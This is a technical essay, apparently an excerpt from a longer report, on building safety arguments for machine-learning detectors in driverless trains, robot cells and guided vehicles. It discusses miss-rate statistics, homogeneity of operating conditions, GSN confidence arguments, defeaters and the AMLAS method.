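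Their search for weak spots shows how hard it is to check that a condition is homogeneous. They cut pictures of people out of RailSem19, a public data set of railway scenes, and had CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, label each person's age, sex, clothing and other features. An algorithm then looked for combinations of up to four features for which a person detector did unusually badly. The detector did considerably worse on the five weakest groups than on the data set as a whole. However, CLIP had trouble with less conspicuous features on real pictures, including posture, the feature that matters for a crouching worker.

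Zeller and Schnitzer describe which parts of the safety argument the project completed. It worked from a list of 22 concerns about AI, such as wrong labels and poor robustness, and looked for evidence that the developers had dealt with each. They found suitable methods for many of them, but the project could not demonstrate that it had resolved these four:

- **Synthetic data.** The team could not sufficiently demonstrate that the gap between simulated and real pictures was harmless, so an error rate from simulation might not apply on the track.
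- **Corner cases.** The team lacked methods to find the rare, difficult situations within the operational design domain, where the error rate may be much higher.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address the separation and reduction of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, or its monitoring in operation.
- **Data drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed, but the team had not applied them to this train.

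All four affect whether someone could defend a 1% error rate, so the objective remains a target. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in the project's final report from the German standards body DIN, likewise describe the outcome as a foundation for future standards. The project produced two specifications, one on railway AI terminology and one on describing operational design domains. Weiß and colleagues report that Fraunhofer also helped draft a plan for a third, on choosing metrics for safety-critical AI, but that important partners lacked the resources and the project prioritized other topics.

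### A hazard rate for a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a hazard rate for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. Their tolerable rate for overlooking an obstacle is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. They consider it strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They assume that each of the six channels misses 4% of obstacles, because published results suggest that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing currently gets below 2%. Multiplying these rates gives a miss probability of 0.16% for one two-channel module and about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for all three modules. The train meets an obstacle or has degraded images twice a day, or 1/12 times an hour, so the hazard rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

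This is almost 300 times better than the tolerable rate. A single module would not be enough, since 0.0016/12 gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ here, which looks like a mistake, because it later gives a rate of less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each module.

The large margin depends on the channels failing independently, which the paper does not demonstrate. With two demands a day, the whole system can miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million and still meet the tolerable rate. If one obstacle in 10,000 got past all six channels, the hazard rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 80 times the tolerable rate. To show directly that joint misses are rare enough, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss.

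Combining modules also reduces availability. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so a false alarm in any of them stops it. If each module raised a false alarm once every 300 hours, the train would make an unnecessary stop about every 100 hours. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such trains.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults and does not support multiplying the error rates of trained networks. They conclude that the current railway standards alone are not enough to certify the detector and that the operator would also need ANSI/UL 4600. For the rest of the software, they follow the traditional approach of neglecting any remaining faults if the developers meet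 the SIL 4 process requirements. They assign a probability only to the errors that come from learning, which they still call systematic.

Their demand rate also shows that a PFD can't be judged on its own. A detector with safe.trAIn's PFD of 1% would miss an obstacle every 1,200 hours if it met two a day. That is more than 8,000 times the rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour that Gleirscher and colleagues tolerate. To stay within that rate, the train could meet an obstacle only once in 100,000 hours. The two projects concern different trains, and both targets may be reasonable, but comparing them requires knowing how often people and objects are on the track.

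### Person detection beside a robot arm

Kurzidem and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, developed a system much like the one in the robot cell. Three ceiling cameras watch a robot arm. The arm must stop when the detector finds a person but may continue when an automated vehicle passes. They derived a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour from a risk assessment, which corresponds to performance level b in the machinery standards.

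Their test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 marked people, of whom the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. The team had looked for difficult cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered by clothing. The 25% is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not estimate the error rate in an ordinary factory.

To meet the limit, they consider combining successive frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing someone in nine frames in a row would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵. They stress that this works only if the detector has no systematic errors. Their own tests found several that extra frames alone would not fix, including missing a person bending down to tie a shoe and another behind a large box.

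The comparison also mixes units, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one sequence of nine frames, while the limit applies to an hour. If three people entered every hour, the expected rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and nine frames would no longer be enough even with independent misses. More frames also take time. At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the maximum speed the team assumes, covers more than 1.4 metres in that time.

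Kurzidem and colleagues argue that a safety case needs qualitative arguments as well as this calculation, because tests of a complex network yield only limited data, which is open to interpretation. These arguments draw on evidence about properties such as robustness, which engineers describe in general terms and then make specific enough to check. In one example, adding very slight noise to clear pictures must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. Passing this check makes one possible cause of missed people less likely, but it doesn't show how often the detector misses them.

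The team also responds to each weakness it found. The three cameras view the arm from different angles, so a box that hides someone from one camera may not hide the person from another. A conventional motion detector runs beside the network to catch people in unusual postures, though it may miss a worker who kneels motionless to tie a shoe. The team has yet to evaluate these measures in another round of development. If no measure is sufficient, the developers can renegotiate the safety requirement under their process with the people who set it.

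## How is the claim argued, and what would defeat it?

Suppose the robot cell's engineers must convince an assessor, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 1% of people inside condition c. They have recorded 299 entries without a miss, which is statistically enough to support that claim. Most of the written argument must explain why those entries are good evidence about the next person who walks in.

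The engineers begin by defining the terms of the claim. Condition c is one bay of the factory with its ceiling lights on, the arm at its capped speed and only trained staff inside the fence. "The detector" means one version of the network with its camera, image processing and decision threshold. Each person's entry counts as one demand, and the detector misses the person if it doesn't stop the arm in time. The engineers also state that they classify errors from the point of view of a factory that can't retrain the network. These definitions are the context of the claim, and six sub-claims go with it:

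| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Condition c is homogeneous | Comparison of labelled subgroups, a second model trained to predict misses, knowledge of the bay |
| The tests are representative | A plan for recording entries at random times, and a log showing that nobody discarded a recording |
| The analysis accounts for dependence | Whole entries as demands, many different workers, a test for excess variance between them |
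| The system enforces the condition | The fence, the fixed lamps, and tests of the light sensor that stops the arm |
| The detector is unchanged since the tests | Checksums of the network and its settings, maintenance records for the camera |
| The rate is tolerable | A risk assessment and a count of how often people enter |

If the tests are representative and the analysis accounts for dependence, the count gives an upper bound on the average miss rate during the test period. The bound also holds in later months if the operating condition is enforced, the detector is unchanged, and the mix of entries stays the same. If the entries are homogeneous, the mix no longer matters, and the engineers can apply the 1% to each entry as well as to the average. The last sub-claim concerns whether the rate makes the cell safe, not whether the rate is correct. It is needed because a detector that misses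 fewer than 1% of people may still be too dangerous in a bay that someone enters every minute.

### Context, evidence and inference

Engineers often draw a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links each claim to its context, sub-claims and evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, treat each of these links as an assertion that needs a justification. They distinguish three kinds:

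- An assertion about context holds that the background information is appropriate and trustworthy. In the robot cell, the engineers assert that "ceiling lights on" describes the lighting well enough.
- An assertion about evidence holds that the evidence is adequate for the claim and free of serious flaws. It would fail if the testers had accidentally run a different version of the network.
- An assertion about inference holds that the sub-claims, if true, are a sufficient reason to believe the claim they support.

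Hawkins and colleagues put the reasons for trusting these assertions into a separate confidence argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system, so it is shorter and its weak points are easier to find. By this rule, the sub-claims about representative tests and dependence belong in the confidence argument, because they describe the tests rather than the robot.

For each assertion, the confidence argument has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the engineers have identified the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern.

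Burton and Herd apply the three kinds to machine learning in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. One of their examples is a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs to a pedestrian detector. The context is that such inputs occur in service and cause errors, and the evidence is an experiment in which the monitor recognizes them. The inference is that rejecting them is a relevant way to reduce failures. Burton and Herd warn that this inference can be weak even if the experiment succeeds, because a network's errors are hard to trace to their causes.

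### The aleatoric treatment as an inference

Treating the error as aleatoric also requires an inference. The engineers conclude from a count of past entries that every future entry in c has the same small probability of a miss, but the count alone doesn't justify this conclusion.

Suppose six of the 299 people crouched, and the detector found all six. From six crouches, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate for crouching people is below 39%. If that rate is just under 39% and the detector misses nobody else, the overall rate is about 0.8%, and the claim of 1% is true. If the factory then changes how it restocks its pallets, and crouches rise from 2% to 5% of entries, the overall rate rises to about 2%. The engineers counted correctly, sampled at random and did not change the network, but their conclusion fails because the probability of a miss was never the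 same for every entry.

A confidence argument for the aleatoric treatment could start by noting that nobody can predict who will enter or in what posture, and that no search has found a group with a clearly higher miss rate. The gaps are the small number of crouches and any unlabelled factors. To reduce the first gap, the engineers could record another 59 independent entries by people crouching in varied positions. If the detector misses none of them, the miss rate for crouching people is below about 5%, so crouching would add at most 0.25 percentage points to the overall miss rate even after the change in restocking. For the unlabelled factors, the engineers can only explain, from their knowledge of the bay, why they expect few surprises.

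### Which doubts can be quantified?

Burton and Herd combine Dow's four levels of uncertainty with a scale of severity from the philosophers Bradley and Drechsler. Severity depends on how much information is available for a judgement. Under certainty, the engineers know everything relevant about the system. Under mild uncertainty, they know enough for a precise judgement, such as a probability. Severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise judgement, and ignorance allows none.

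Burton and Herd don't rate the six sub-claims, but their definitions suggest the following ratings for the robot cell:

| Sub-claim | Doubt that engineers can quantify | Doubt that they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous condition | Differences between labelled groups (level 2, mild) | A factor that nobody recorded (level 4, severe) |
| Representative tests | Luck in which entries the sample contains (level 2, mild) | Whether the test months resemble later ones (level 3, severe) |
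| Dependence accounted for | Similarity between entries by the same worker (level 2, mild) | An unknown cause that links different workers' entries (level 4, severe) |
| Condition enforced | How often lamps and light sensors fail (level 2, mild) | A kind of departure that nobody has imagined (level 4, ignorance) |
| Detector unchanged | Whether the installed files match the tested ones (almost certain) | Whether anything outside those files affects the decision (level 3, severe) |
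| Rate tolerable | How often people enter (level 2, mild) | How badly a miss would injure someone (level 3, severe) |

The table leaves out level 1, the chance that the detector will miss the next person, because that is what the claim describes. It also leaves out how much risk a factory should accept, because that is a value judgement and not a gap in knowledge.

Burton and Herd require every assertion in a high-confidence argument to have only mild uncertainty at each of the four levels. The doubts in the right-hand column are more than mild, so the argument doesn't meet this standard. Recording another 1,000 entries in the same way would mostly reduce the doubts in the middle column.

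Engineers can sometimes avoid a severe doubt by changing the requirement. Burton and Herd give the example of a pedestrian detector whose developers can't fully define what a pedestrian looks like, and suggest requiring it to detect all obstacles, human or not. The robot arm could likewise stop for anything that enters the zone, although it would then stop for every cart.

Ignorance is harder to deal with because the engineers don't know what to look for. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, its users learned that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, and a test that only counted missed cancers would have recorded such a case as a success.

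### What the 95% covers

The 95% describes the test procedure. It isn't the probability that a passing detector is good enough, because that also depends on which detectors are tested.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 detectors, of which 900 miss 1.2% of people and 100 miss 0.1%. About 24 of the worse detectors and 74 of the better ones would pass the test by detecting all 299 entries. About a quarter of the detectors that pass therefore miss more than 1% of people, even though the manufacturer applied the test correctly.

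The 95% also holds only if the sub-claims are true. Suppose the engineers treat the test's 5% as their remaining doubt about the rate, and also assign a 5% doubt to each of the five sub-claims that the rate depends on. The six doubts add up to at most 30%, so the engineers can be at least 70% confident in the claim. If they record 459 entries without a miss instead of 299, the statistical confidence rises to 99%, but this minimum rises only to 74%. Their actual confidence may be higher, because the claim can be true even if one of the reasons for it is wrong.

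The weak part of this calculation is the 5% for each sub-claim, which the engineers have to estimate by judgement. Researchers have proposed several methods for combining such estimates into one score for a whole argument, but Burton and Herd object that these methods need reliable inputs and are therefore subjective themselves. Hawkins and colleagues likewise hold that, except for purely statistical evidence, engineers must first reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from. The calculation still helps engineers decide what to do next, since it shows that investigating the weakest sub-claim would help more than another month of recordings.

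The engineers should therefore report the 95% as the confidence level of the test, next to a list of the assumptions behind it.

### Defeaters and repairs

People who write a safety argument usually want the system to be approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names this confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with arguments that engineers write only after they have built the system. His method has them look for ways in which the system may not be safe. For the detector, they could write down possible defeaters before the tests begin, together with the observation that would reveal each one:

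| Sub-claim | Defeater | Observation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous condition | The detector misses most people who crouch behind a pallet | Most recorded misses show a crouch | Keep pallets out of the zone or retrain the network, then measure again |
| Representative tests | The tests left out the night shift | Crouches are five times as common in service recordings as in the tests | Withdraw the claim for the night shift until tests cover it |
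| Dependence accounted for | Only 15 workers made all 299 entries | The recording log lists the same few names | Count each worker as a single demand, and claim about 18% instead of 1% until more workers have taken part |
| Condition enforced | The light sensor doesn't react to a dead lamp | The camera's pictures get darker while the arm keeps moving | Add a second light sensor of a different type |
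| Detector unchanged | An update altered the decision threshold | The checksums no longer match | Restore the tested version, or withdraw the claim and test the new one |
| Rate tolerable | People enter ten times as often as the risk assessment assumed | The light barrier counts one entry an hour | Add an independent channel, such as a laser scanner |

A defeater can give evidence that the claim is false, or it can remove the reason for believing it. If the detector missed 12 of the next 600 people, the engineers would have direct evidence against the 1% claim, because a detector with a 1% miss rate would miss 12 or more only about one time in fifty. If they learned instead that a tester had deleted all the blurred recordings, the true rate might still be below 1%, but they would no longer have a good reason to believe it.

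Kaas argues in *Assuring AI safety* that people who call an AI system safe are claiming to know it is safe, if they have a well-structured argument based on defeasible evidence, which later findings can overturn. An assessor who accepts this view should expect the engineers to keep looking for such findings after approval. The third version of the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), published as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), added provisions for dialectic arguments, so engineers can include a challenge in the same diagram as the claim it attacks.

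The condition and the detector can change at any time after the engineers finish their argument. To handle such changes, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes keeping the argument about operation separate from the design-time argument and connecting the two at marked places called operational claim points. In the robot cell, one point could connect the claim "the system enforces the condition" to the schedule for checking the lamps. If the factory stops doing the checks, the engineers can then see which claim loses its support.

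Some changes to the detector happen before it enters service. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, engineers develop a network with one software library and install it with a lighter version for small computers. The lighter version stores weights less precisely, which may make the detector worse. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the hardware used in service.

After retraining the network or narrowing the condition, the engineers have to measure the rate again on new entries. Adding a laser scanner doesn't change the 1%, but it requires a further sub-claim that the scanner and the camera rarely miss the same person.

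If no repair is good enough, Burton and Herd expect the operator to restrict the system further or take it out of service until someone can construct a new argument. They also allow engineers to revise the argument and relax a restriction if experience in service removes a doubt.

### Comparison with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument while developers build the model. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with blanks for system details. Engineers have applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

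Several of the six sub-claims have a counterpart in AMLAS. The deployment template, for example, includes claims that differences in hardware or software do no harm and that somebody will manage any violated assumptions during operation. But Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety assurance from claims about reliability, so they want verification data to be challenging and to over-represent realistic situations that are likely to cause problems. Such data are good for finding defeaters, but they don't give the miss rate in service without re-weighting.

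AMLAS also treats variation within the operating conditions differently. In its main example, a car's stop-sign detector must meet the same performance limit across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and sign damage. If the miss rate stays below a limit in every situation, no change in how often each one occurs can push the average above it. The engineers then don't have to show that the rates are equal, but they need enough tests in each situation, and a factor missing from the list can still defeat the claim.

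The stop-sign example also shows how the wording of a requirement can hide dependence. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could pass by finding 19 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. The same detector would fail if they applied the 95% to each sign separately. The example then replaces this requirement with a limit on mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and errors in position into one score and so doesn't show the miss rate. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for safety requirements is still an open problem.

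AMLAS has no separate step for deciding whether to treat errors as random. Engineers could defend the aleatoric treatment in the verification template, which has a box for justifying their approach to verification.

### Two criteria for a guided vehicle

The written argument for the robot cell supports only a numerical limit, so it matches one of the two branches that Kläs and colleagues recommend. The other branch has to show that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

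The two branches need different evidence. Suppose an automated guided vehicle, which carries goods around a warehouse without a driver, uses a neural network to recognize when a worker waves it through. The dangerous error is detecting this gesture when nobody has made it. For the numerical limit, the engineers count such errors on test data that the developers never used. For the other branch, they show that the developers kept improving the data and the model until further improvements were no longer worth the effort. The test results don't help with this, because a network can meet the limit easily and still have a weakness that could be removed with little effort.

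Engineers may treat the network's errors as aleatoric, or random, only in the numerical branch, because there they need to know how often errors will occur. In the other branch, they must treat the same errors as epistemic and ask what caused them. If someone finds that two days of extra recordings would halve the error rate, the numerical claim is unaffected, but the developers can no longer claim to have done everything reasonably practicable.
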